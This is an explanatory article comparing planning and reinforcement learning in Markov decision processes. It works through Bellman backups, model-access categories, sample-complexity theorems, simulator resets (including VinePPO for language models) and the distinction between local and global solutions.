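# Planning and reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes: model access and solution storage

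## What problem do planning and reinforcement learning both solve?

Planning and reinforcement learning (RL) are two families of algorithms for sequential decision-making, where each action affects both the immediate reward and the situations that come later. Route-finding, robot control and board games all have this form. Both families usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), and both look for a way of acting that maximizes long-run reward.

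If planning and reinforcement learning (RL) solve the same problem, they must differ in method, and researchers commonly distinguish them in one of two ways. One is to call an algorithm planning if it has a model, meaning something that predicts the result of any action in any state on demand, and RL if it doesn't. The other is to call it planning if it works out a temporary solution for the current situation, and RL if it keeps a permanent solution for every state. The two tests often agree, but they conflict on value iteration, a method from the 1950s that computes the value of every state from a full description of the problem, and on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) points out that both algorithms use a model, which would make them planning, and store a solution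 for all states, which would make them RL.

### The Markov decision process

An MDP describes an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each discrete step, the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, then the environment moves to a next state s′ and returns a numerical reward r(s, a, s′). The function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. A rule for where the agent starts and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 complete the definition. Planning and control researchers often minimise costs where RL researchers maximise rewards, but flipping the sign converts one version into the other.

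"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. For example, a description of a chess position that omits whether the king has already moved fails this requirement, because the right to castle depends on it.

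A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. Search researchers call the same thing a contingency plan or a strategy. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the return G is their discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also determines how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 now and 0 on the next step, and the second gives 0 now and 2 on the next step. Each round is worth 1 under the first action and 2γ under the second, so the first is better when γ is below 0.5 and the second is better when γ is above 0.5.

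The agent cannot maximise the return directly, since chance has a hand in it, so the target is the expected return. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s first and following π afterwards. Both have a useful recursive structure, because the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

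Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′) ]

The outer sum is over actions and the inner sum is over next states. In words, a state's value is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, a policy that does at least as well as any other from every state. Its values, V∗ and Q∗, satisfy a version of the equation in which the agent takes the best action where the earlier equation averaged over the policy's choices:

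Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) ]

V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a)

Together these two lines are the Bellman optimality equation. With n states there are n equations in the n unknown values of V∗, and for a finite MDP they have exactly one solution. An agent that has V∗ can act optimally by using P and r to look one step ahead and choose the best action. An agent that has Q∗ can take the action with the largest stored value, without knowing where that action leads. Sutton and Barto describe Q∗ as a cache of the results of all the one-step searches.

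### A three-state example

One example MDP has three states, S, L and R, plus a terminal state. The agent starts at S, where it can go "left" or "right". Going left always leads to L, but going right sometimes leads to L instead of R.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | left | L | 1 | 0 |
| S | right | R | 0.8 | 0 |
| S | right | L | 0.2 | 0 |
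| L | leave | end | 1 | 5 |
| R | leave | end | 1 | 10 |

The discount factor is 0.9. Nothing happens after the end, so its value is 0, and the values of the two states before it follow at once: V∗(L) = 5 and V∗(R) = 10. For the two actions at S, the optimality equation gives

Q∗(S, left) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

Q∗(S, right) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

The optimal policy goes right, and V∗(S) = 8.1. This value is the average of two possible returns, weighted by their probabilities: 9 if the agent reaches R (probability 0.8) and 4.5 if it slips to L (probability 0.2). An agent that chose its action at S by tossing a fair coin would have a value there of 6.3, halfway between the values of going left and going right.

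A planning researcher would probably draw this as a tree. S is a decision node, where the agent needs only one good branch. "Right" leads to a chance node, where the agent must consider every branch, weighted by its probability. Moerland and colleagues note that the planning literature calls this an AND-OR graph, with OR for the agent's choices and AND for the environment's. An RL researcher would more likely fill in a table of Q-values from experience and end up with the same numbers.

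### Backups and bootstrapping

The example is small enough to solve by hand, working backwards from the end. Most algorithms in both families do something similar by repetition, using the Bellman equation, which the correct values satisfy, as a rule for improving estimates. To update the estimate for s, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation using the current estimates for the states that can follow s, and stores the result as the new estimate. This step is called a backup because it carries value information back from later states to earlier ones.

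Suppose all estimates start at zero. Backing up S first leaves its estimate at zero, because the estimates for L and R are still zero. Backing up L and R gives 5 and 10, and backing up S after that gives 8.1. The order of the backups can therefore matter a good deal, even though the final values do not depend on it.

The backup just described is an expected one, which averages over all possible next states and so needs their probabilities. A sample backup uses one observed outcome. The agent goes right, sees where it lands, and moves its old estimate a fraction α (alpha, the step size) of the way towards what that outcome suggests:

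Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here V(s′) is the largest current Q-estimate at s′. Once V(L) is 5 and V(R) is 10, landing in R moves Q(S, right) towards 9 and landing in L moves it towards 4.5. Over many trials the estimate hovers around 8.1, and it settles there if α shrinks at a suitable rate. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 affect the estimate only through how often each outcome occurs, so the calculation never uses them explicitly.

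Both kinds of backup compute the new estimate for one state from existing estimates for others, which Sutton and Barto call bootstrapping. This saves a lot of work because the algorithm need not follow every path to its end, but an error in one estimate can spread to others. If the agent wrongly believed R to be worth 6, a backup would give Q(S, right) = 5.22, which is far too low but still above 4.5. If it believed R to be worth 4, the result would be 3.78 and the agent would go left. Monte Carlo methods instead wait for each run to finish and average the actual returns. Those averages cannot inherit a mistake about R, but the agent learns nothing until the run is over.

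According to Sutton and Barto, planning and learning both estimate value functions through updates called backups. They differ in that planning uses experience generated by a model, while learning uses experience generated by the real environment. A learning rule can often run unchanged on simulated experience. This is a strong reason to treat the two fields as one subject, and it helps explain why the boundary between them is hard to place, since one cannot tell from an update rule alone which field it came from.

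### Tables and function approximation

So far each state has had its own entry in a table. On modern computers this works for millions of states, but it fails for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. Although the rules of backgammon are fully known, Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018. The number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe a state, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

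Memory is only part of it. An agent that learns from experience would also have to visit all those states to fill in their entries, and in large problems almost every state it meets is new. It needs some way to carry over what it learned in similar states. Function approximation supplies this by replacing the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, w, and far fewer weights than there are states. The formula may be a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Each backup then becomes a training example, a state s paired with a target value u, and the algorithm nudges the weights so that the output v(s, w) moves towards u:

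w ← w + α [ u − v(s, w) ] ∇v(s, w)

The gradient ∇v lists how much the output changes with each weight. All states share the weights, so an update at one state changes the estimates for many others, including states the agent has never seen.

Gerald Tesauro built the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. Its first version used a neural network with 198 input units and 40 hidden units, so it had about 8,000 connection weights to cover 10²⁰ positions. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as the best earlier programs, which had relied on extensive expert knowledge.

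With fewer weights than states, the estimates can no longer all be right. Making one state's value more accurate generally makes another's less so, and training has to favour some states, usually the ones the agent visits most. For an extreme case, suppose the formula in the three-state example must give L and R the same value, and the agent always goes right, so that it visits R four times as often as L. The single value with the smallest average squared error is 9. Backing up from that gives 8.1 for both Q(S, right), which is exactly correct, and Q(S, left), which is badly wrong. The agent predicts its own results perfectly but no longer has a reason to prefer going right. Errors in real approximators are less clear-cut, but Sutton and Barto think it possible that TD-Gammon, despite its skill, chose badly in a large fraction of backgammon positions, ones that never come up in games between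 experts.

### How the two fields grew apart

Planning developed in several disciplines that mostly assumed a known model. In the mid-1950s, Bellman and others developed dynamic programming, a family of methods that solves control problems through the Bellman equation, and in 1957 Bellman introduced the MDP. Operations researchers and control engineers took up this work. Meanwhile, artificial intelligence researchers built search methods, which explore outward from a starting state. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm dates from 1959. A∗, which dates from 1968, adds an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance to search promising paths first.

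Reinforcement learning grew out of the psychology of animal learning, especially Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", which says that responses that bring satisfaction become more likely to recur. Alan Turing sketched a machine based on this principle in 1948, and in the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player from matchboxes and coloured beads, adding or removing beads after each game. Such work then became rare for two decades as researchers turned to learning from labelled examples. Sutton and Barto attribute the long separation between reinforcement learning and control theory mainly to their different disciplines and goals. They also suspect that dynamic programming looked unpromising for learning because it seemed to need an exact model and its simplest form runs backwards in time, whereas a learner has to move forwards. In their account, the two were fully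 united only in 1989, when Chris Watkins cast reinforcement learning as a way of solving MDPs. Some separation has persisted since then. Moerland and colleagues observe that a classic AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig covers search in four chapters and reinforcement learning in another, much later one.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program combined planning and learning early on. Samuel, who worked at IBM, wrote the first version in 1952 and had one that learned by 1955. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program planned each move by searching ahead from the current position, scoring the positions at the edge of the search with a weighted sum of features, and passing the scores back on the assumption that each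 side would pick its best move. It learned in two ways. In "rote learning", it saved each position it met together with the score from the search. When a later search ended at a saved position, the program used the stored score, which already reflected the earlier search, so it looked further ahead without extra computation. In "learning by generalization", it adjusted the feature weights after each pair of moves to shift the score of the earlier position towards the result of a new search from the later one. This is now called a bootstrapped backup with function approximation.

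Samuel's method used no explicit rewards and gave the ends of games no special treatment, so nothing tied the scores to winning. A scoring function that rates every position the same is consistent with itself, just as zero everywhere would satisfy the Bellman equation in the three-state example if the 5 and the 10 were deleted. Samuel knew of this risk and tried to prevent it by giving a large fixed weight to having more pieces than the opponent. Even so, the program sometimes got worse during long runs of self-play, and Samuel had to reset its largest weight to zero. Fairly good amateur opponents found the program "tricky but beatable".

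Samuel's second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), combined a better learning scheme with much deeper search, achieved partly through alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The program improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters. Moerland and colleagues cite the paper as an early case of model-based reinforcement learning, their name for algorithms that use a model and also store a solution for all states. They also put value iteration and AlphaZero in this category.

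## What does it mean for an algorithm to have a model?

To solve an MDP, an algorithm has to find out where actions lead. In the three-state example, a table lists this for every action. Many algorithms instead use queries, in which they submit a state and an action and receive information about the next state and the reward. Moerland and colleagues classify this access by whether the algorithm may query any state in any order or must continue from the state its last query produced, and by whether a query returns every possible next state with its probability or a single next state drawn at random.

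Moerland and colleagues call access *reversible* when the algorithm can choose any state freely, because it can try one action, then go back and try another. Access is *irreversible* when the algorithm must continue from the resulting state. They also call this second kind resettable, because RL algorithms that have it can usually start over from a state drawn from the starting distribution. Access is *descriptive* if it returns the full distribution and *generative* if it returns one sample. They define a model as reversible access of either sort, descriptive or generative. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, adds that the model may be known in advance or learned from data.

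Combining the two questions gives four cells:

| | Descriptive (all next states, with probabilities) | Generative (one sampled next state) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Value iteration | Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) |
| Irreversible | No known algorithm | Q-learning |

Value iteration uses expected backups, so it needs the probabilities. MCTS, which grows a search tree from the current state by repeated simulation, needs only samples but has to return to the same state many times. Q-learning applies a sample backup to each step the agent takes, so it needs only the outcome of that step. Moerland and colleagues know of no practical case of the remaining combination, in which an agent would see all the probabilities but could not go back. Such an agent could build a descriptive model of the states it had visited by storing the probabilities.

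Reversible descriptive access is the most informative. An algorithm that has it can simulate reversible generative access by sampling from the probabilities, and an algorithm with reversible generative access can simulate irreversible access by moving only forwards. More informative access is also harder to obtain. Full probabilities are usually the hardest to get, while acting in the real world provides irreversible samples by definition.

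### The queries on the three-state example

Suppose an algorithm already knows that L has value 5 and R has value 10, and needs Q∗(S, right). With reversible descriptive access, one query returns the transition probabilities, 0.8 for R and 0.2 for L, and an expected backup then gives exactly 8.1.

With reversible generative access, the same query returns either R or L. Repeating it 100 times might produce 83 Rs and 17 Ls, which gives an estimate of 8.235. The typical error after 100 queries is about 0.18, and halving it takes four times as many queries.

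With irreversible access, an agent that goes right and lands in R has to leave R and finish the run before it can go right again. Each sample takes two steps, whereas with a model it would take one query. The difference is small here, but it grows with the distance between the start and the state of interest. Exploration can take far more steps. If the agent could not go left, and going right led to L only once in a thousand times, it would need 1,000 runs on average to see L. With a model, it could query L immediately.

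*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) had earlier used "irreversible" in the same way, for a single continuous run with no resets. It contrasted such a run with a *generative model*, a black box that takes any state and action and returns a sampled next state and reward. A generative model provides less information than a table of probabilities, but it removes the need to explore. For this reason, Kearns and colleagues thought that results about generative models blur the line between planning and learning.

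### Choosing one action in a huge MDP

Value iteration becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. Kearns and colleagues showed that a generative model lets a planner avoid listing them. Their algorithm, sparse sampling, starts at the current state and uses the model to sample C next states for each action. It repeats this at every sampled state, to a depth of H steps. It then assigns a value of zero to the states at the bottom and backs values up to the root, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the value of the best action at each state.

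In the three-state example with C = 3, the samples for "right" might be R, R and L. Their average value is about 8.33, so the estimate is 7.5 for going right and 4.5 for going left, and the algorithm goes right. There is a 0.8% chance that all three samples are L, in which case the two actions look equally good.

Three samples would be just as useful if R stood for a million different states, each worth about 10. We would learn almost nothing from them about which states are likely, but we would still get a fair estimate of the average value. The choice of action depends only on that average, so the calculation does not depend on the number of states.

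The theorem covers any MDP with k actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, including MDPs with infinitely many states. It also assumes that referring to a state takes constant time. For any ε > 0, the policy's value is within ε of optimal from every state. The running time per decision is of order (kC)ᴴ, where neither C nor H depends on the number of states.

They do depend strongly on γ and ε. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formulas in the theorem give a depth of about 100 and a tree with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ nodes. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to its square root, which is still infeasible in this case. Merging repeated states helps more when only a few states are reachable. Planners can also replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimated values.

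Kearns and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in general. Their counterexample is a tree of depth H in which each state has two actions and one randomly chosen leaf has a reward. An algorithm with only a generative model needs on the order of 2ᴴ queries to find that leaf. A model therefore does not make planning efficient by itself. Sparse sampling avoids value iteration's dependence on the number of states, but its computation grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

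### Estimating the value of every action

If an algorithm needs Q∗ for all states, the number of states matters again. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out how many queries this takes. Their algorithm queries every state and action equally often, records how frequently each next state appears, and runs value iteration on these frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. They assumed N state-action pairs, with N finite, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor below 1. To get every entry of Q∗ right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, a constant multiple of the following number of samples is enough:

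N log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

The number of samples required slightly more than doubles when the number of states doubles, quadruples when the permitted error is halved, and increases 1,000-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

Earlier proofs had a fourth power of 1 − γ, where this one has a third, because they allowed for sampling errors as large as the biggest possible return at every step. Azar and colleagues instead tracked the variance of the return, which obeys an equation much like the Bellman equation. The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole return, so they cannot all be large.

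They also proved that, for small enough ε and δ, every algorithm needs this many samples on some MDPs, up to a constant factor. In these MDPs, states tend to lead back to themselves, so a small error in the estimated probability of staying compounds over many steps. No method can therefore do much better in the worst case than estimating the probabilities and then planning with them.

*Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013), the journal version, extended the analysis to policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) points out that these guarantees do not cover every level of accuracy, and that accurate values may not yield an equally accurate policy, since a policy can lose a little at each step. Li, Wei and colleagues partly closed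 these gaps by proving that the model-based approach is optimal once it has about N/(1 − γ) samples, whereas earlier results had required at least N/(1 − γ)².

### Simulators that return only to visited states

A generative model accepts any state as input, so using one requires a way to specify any state. A video-game emulator can save its memory and reload it, but nobody can construct a valid memory state for a level that no player has reached. Theorists call such a system a *local simulator*, meaning that the agent can return to any state it has already seen, but to no others. They call a full generative model a *global simulator*.

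Moerland and colleagues' grid has no separate category for local simulators, although MCTS, their example of reversible generative access, needs only a local simulator because it revisits only states that it has reached from the root. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) describes AlphaGo and its successors as using local simulators. It also cites Go-Explore, which returned to promising earlier states in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and beat the best agents trained without such resets by a wide margin.

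How much this kind of access helps depends on the problem. When states fit in a table, an agent with irreversible access can explore systematically by trying new actions in states it recognises. If almost every state is new, the agent can't rely on recognising states and has to start with a class of candidate functions. Theorems about such an agent need assumptions about that class.

In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved that the type of access an algorithm has can make an exponential difference to the number of samples it needs. They assumed that Q∗ is a weighted sum of d known features and that the best action in every state beats the next best by at least a fixed amount. A polynomial number of samples is then enough with a generative model, but with irreversible access some of these MDPs require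 a number exponential in d or in the length of a run, whichever is smaller. The hard MDPs have exponentially many actions, and at every step the run has at least an even chance of entering a dead end. An agent with irreversible access can identify the best action only by choosing it by chance or by reaching the last step without entering a dead end. An algorithm with a generative model can query the last step directly and work out the weights from the rewards there.

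Mhammedi and colleagues studied what a learner can do with a local simulator when the functions need not be linear. They assumed that the candidates include Q∗ and that the MDP has low *coverability*. This means that, for some modest C, there is a distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution gives it. The learner does not need to know this distribution. Under these assumptions, their algorithm, SimGolf, finds a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes that is polynomial in C, the length of a run and the accuracy, and that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

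SimGolf discards candidates that violate the Bellman equation and acts on the most optimistic one that remains. The three-state example shows why resets help it test candidates. The correct candidate has Q(S, right) = 8.1, but a single trial gives a target of either 9 or 4.5, so its average squared discrepancy is 3.24. For a wrong candidate that values both L and R at 9, the target is 8.1 whatever the outcome, so its discrepancy at S is zero. A test strict enough to catch small errors elsewhere would reject the correct candidate because of the noise at S. By resetting to S and averaging 100 outcomes, SimGolf can reduce the correct candidate's average squared discrepancy to about 0.03. Algorithms without resets handle the noise by assuming that the Bellman backup of any candidate is also in the class, which is a much stronger requirement than the class including Q∗.

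Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their two assumptions are insufficient without resets. SimGolf is impractical because finding the most optimistic candidate takes too much computation. Their second algorithm, RVFS, is computationally efficient but needs a stricter form of coverability. Its candidates must also either include V∗ and an optimal policy, in an MDP where the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin, or cover the values of all policies and the improvements on those policies. For a learner with only state value functions and no class of policies, the result requires using the simulator to choose each action as well as to train, because V∗, unlike Q∗, does not give the value of each action.

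Resets are much less useful to a learner that has a class of policies but no candidate value functions. According to *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023), the number of queries a learner with a generative model needs to find the best policy in a class depends on the class's worst coverability across all possible MDPs. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this number need not fall when the MDP at hand is easier than the worst one. Even with a coverability of 2 and a class that contains every improvement on its own policies, a learner may need exponentially many queries.

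Their construction resembles a combination lock. Only one sequence of H actions earns the reward, any mistake ruins the attempt, and observations almost never repeat, so the learner cannot tell whether it is still following the correct sequence. A generative model does not help because only a vanishing fraction of the observations the learner could query come from that sequence. This does not contradict the result for SimGolf, because a short list of value functions that is sure to include Q∗ is a lot of prior knowledge, and here the list would have to be extremely long.

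One remedy is to let the learner restart from states drawn from a useful distribution. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, determined how much this helps when the policy class includes an optimal policy. If the distribution only covers each state about as well as any policy would visit it, the number of samples needed can still be exponential in the run length H. If it also covers the outcomes of every individual action, the number is exponential in √H. For a run of 100 steps, the exponent then scales with 10 instead of 100. Li's algorithm works backwards through the run in blocks. Longer blocks require more random action sequences, and shorter ones create more boundaries at which errors multiply, so the algorithm uses blocks of √H steps to balance the two.

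Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtained polynomial complexity by combining such a distribution, again one that covers the outcomes of every action, with a local simulator. Their proof applies to Block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states generate all the observations and each observation belongs to only one hidden state. The policy class does not have to contain an optimal policy, because the learner looks for the best policy in the class. The algorithm uses resets to learn a model that is only good enough to rank policies. This model is a small table-based MDP in which every policy in the class has nearly the same value as in the real MDP.

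Most practical RL does not use the reversible access that a simulator can provide. Gym, a standard software interface for RL environments, allows resets only to an initial state. *Position: RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* (2026) observes that popular algorithms do not reset simulators to chosen states even when they could. One of these algorithms is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which runs a policy and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. PPO performed better with such resets than without them on MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. Moerland and colleagues' definitions classify algorithms by whether they *use* a model, so ordinary PPO is model-free even inside a perfect simulator.

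### Restarts in the training of language models

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the current state with that token added. These transitions are known exactly, and an algorithm can return to an earlier state by feeding the partial text back in, so this is reversible descriptive access. Researchers still usually call RL for language models "model-free" because the standard algorithms generate each answer from beginning to end without returning to earlier states.

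Knowing the transitions also helps little in deciding what to write. In a typical maths task, the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. Judging whether a half-finished solution will earn that reward is hard because it depends on everything the language model goes on to write. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to make this judgement.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) replaced the value network with restarts. At each step of a solution, the method feeds the partial text back to the language model, generates nine continuations, and uses the fraction with correct final answers as the value of that point. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step receives a credit of 5/9. The method uses the continuations only to estimate values, and updates the policy on the original solution. The idea comes from a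 2015 algorithm that was little used because few RL environments allowed restarts partway through.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on two mathematical language models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO on both of their benchmarks. The extra continuations made each round of training up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. Time is the fairest basis for comparison because both methods used the same number of training solutions, but VinePPO also had to generate the continuations.

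They also checked the value estimates against averages over 256 continuations. For the larger model on the harder benchmark, PPO's value network came within 0.05 of these averages at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO. For most of training, the value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was least like its training data, while VinePPO's errors shrank.

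GRPO, another widely used algorithm, has no value network. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average, so it goes back only as far as the prompt and gives every token in an answer the same credit. Because VinePPO goes back to arbitrary points and stores what it learns in a network meant for all prompts, it counts as model-based RL under Moerland and colleagues' definition, although Kazemnejad and colleagues present it as a modification of PPO. Other researchers have adapted AlphaZero's methods to language models, using tree search to produce answers and then training on the results.

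### Acting on live websites

Feeding a transcript back to a language model restores an earlier state only if the text is the whole state. Once the model has sent an email or placed an order, replaying the transcript up to that point does not undo the action. A browser's back button likewise returns to the earlier page without cancelling the order. Other people also change the site in the meantime, so even starting over may not lead to the same state. An agent on a live website therefore has irreversible access and cannot undo some of its mistakes.

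WebDreamer, a web agent that Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts the results of actions before choosing one. For each action it considers, a language model describes what the website would probably look like afterwards, and a scoring step rates how far that outcome would advance the task. The agent carries out the best-rated action on the real site, observes the result and repeats the process. The language model is a learned simulator, which the agent can query about several actions from the same page without performing any of them. It therefore meets the definition of a model, but it doesn't make actions on the real site reversible. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a button only shows a preview of an order, the agent may click it and buy something.

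## What is the difference between a local and a global solution?

Moerland and colleagues define a *local solution* as temporarily stored estimates for a subset of the states, and a *global solution* as permanently stored estimates for all of them. A chess program that builds a search tree for the current position and deletes it after moving has a local solution. An agent that keeps a table with a Q-value for every state and action has a global one. Planning methods tend to use local solutions and RL methods global ones. Moerland and colleagues think many researchers know this, although papers seldom discuss it.

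RL methods store global solutions largely because they lack a model. In the three-state example, a planner at S can query "right" a hundred times, average the results, go right and discard the results, because it can repeat the calculation whenever it is at S again. An agent without a model goes right once, lands in R or L, and cannot try again until the next run. It has to keep its estimate for S until then, or the estimate would never reflect more than one outcome. Since it doesn't know which states it will return to, its best option is to keep estimates for all of them.

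### Roots and trials

Moerland and colleagues describe the algorithms of both families with the same two nested loops. The outer loop picks a *root state*, whose estimate the algorithm will try to improve. The inner loop runs *trials* from the root, each of them a single forward sequence of actions and next states. In full, the procedure is:

1. Choose a root state and start a local solution for it, either empty or partly filled from the previous one.
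2. Run a trial by choosing an action, querying the next state and reward, and repeating this to some depth. If the trial stops early, use an estimated value for the last state.
3. Back up the result to the root and update the local solution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget for this root runs out.
5. If the algorithm has a global solution, update it from the local one.
6. Choose the next root.

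Suppose a planner starts at S with a budget of four trials and runs each to the end. Three trials go right and return 9, 9 and 4.5, and one goes left and returns 4.5. The local solution is 7.5 for going right and 4.5 for going left. The planner goes right, and the state it reaches becomes the next root. The planner has no global solution, so it skips step 5.

Q-learning runs one trial of depth one. The agent goes right, lands in L, and looks up its estimate for L. This single result is the local solution, which the agent uses in step 5 to update the table. The next root must be L because the agent is now there. A planner can try a bad action in a trial and then choose a better one in reality, but a model-free agent's trial action is also its real action, so it bears the consequences of every experiment.

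| Algorithm | Next root | Trials per root | Depth of a trial | Global solution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value iteration | Every state in turn | Enough to cover every action and next state | 1 | Yes |
| MCTS | The state that the chosen action leads to | A set number | To the end | No |
| Q-learning | The state that the trial reached | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In this scheme, every algorithm has a local solution, even if that solution is only a single step. Unlike RL, planning has no step 5, so it does not need to keep its estimates after finishing work on a root.

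### One update rule

Steps 3 and 5 can use the same formula:

Q ← Q + η (target − Q)

The target is the newly backed-up value, and η (eta) is the step size, like α in the sample backup. The formula is a gradient-descent step on the squared error ½(target − Q)². The derivative of this error with respect to Q is −(target − Q), so a step in the opposite direction moves Q towards the target.

Many search trees use η = 1/n, where n counts the targets so far. This makes Q the average of the targets. If the targets for going right are 9, 9, 4.5 and 9, the successive estimates are 9, 9, 7.5 and 7.875. The first update has η = 1, so it replaces Q's initial value entirely.

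Tabular Monte Carlo learning often uses a fixed η. With η = 0.1 and a starting value of zero, the same four returns give estimates of 0.9, 1.71, 1.99 and 2.69. The estimate needs many more runs to get near 8.1 and never fully settles there. But a fixed η also gradually reduces the weight of old returns, so a return from 50 updates ago has about 0.5% of the weight of the newest one. This is useful for an estimate that the agent keeps for a long time, because early returns came from a worse policy and no longer reflect what the agent would do.

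However, the step size does not show which family an algorithm belongs to. An RL agent can also average its returns with η = 1/n. Heuristic searches such as A∗ use η = 1, which overwrites the old estimate, because a deeper search usually gives a better-informed estimate. The same update rule can therefore be used for a node in a tree or an entry in a permanent table.

### Coverage and persistence

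The definition of a global solution combines two properties, how many states the solution covers and how long the algorithm keeps it. Solutions that cover more states are usually kept longer, but not always.

Many game programs keep part of the search tree after a move. In the three-state example, a planner that has gone right and landed in R can keep everything below R and delete the rest. It can then reuse its estimates in later decisions, but they still cover only states that the search has reached. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs, goes further by keeping one search tree for a whole proof attempt (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It can return to any earlier state of the proof, so it never has to commit to an intermediate step.

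Chess endgame tables are permanent but cover only part of the game. They give the result under perfect play for positions with few pieces, and programmers compute them by working backwards from final positions. The widely used Syzygy tables take about 150 gigabytes for positions with up to six pieces and about 17 terabytes for those with seven. Most chess positions have more pieces, so the tables are local in terms of the number of states they cover. But the number of pieces never increases during a game, so once a game reaches a position in the tables, all later positions are in them too. The covered positions therefore form a complete MDP, for which the tables are a global solution. Whether a solution is local or global thus depends partly on which states the problem includes.

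Samuel's rote learning is another partial but lasting solution, which permanently saved the checkers positions the program encountered. Unlike the tables, it is not closed, because play could move from a saved position to an unsaved one.

"All states" is also ambiguous when the solution is a neural network. A network returns a value for any state, but the value may be useless for states unlike those in its training data. TD-Gammon's network covered all 10²⁰ backgammon positions in the sense that it returned a value for each, even if many of those values were poor.

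### Dyna-2's two memories

The opposite combination, broad coverage with a short life, occurs in a program for Go on a small 9×9 board. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, called its architecture Dyna-2. It has two sets of weights, θ and θ̄, and estimates an action's value by adding their contributions:

Q̄(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ + φ̄(s, a)·θ̄

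Here φ and φ̄ are lists of features of the position and move. The program updates the permanent memory, θ, from real experience. Before each move, it simulates complete games from the current position and uses them to update the transient memory, θ̄, which it resets to zero at the start of every real game. It updates both memories with Sarsa, a learning rule that moves the value of an action towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next action taken. For Go, Silver and colleagues used a function to convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

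The transient memory learns a correction to the permanent one. In the earlier example, where the formula must give L and R the same value, suppose the permanent memory has learned a value of 9. If the agent lands in L, every simulated run from there returns 5, so the transient memory learns a correction of −4. The combined value of L is then correct, and although the combined value of R is wrong, this does no harm because the agent cannot get from L to R. A small set of weights can thus do better by adapting to the current situation than by using the best compromise for all situations.

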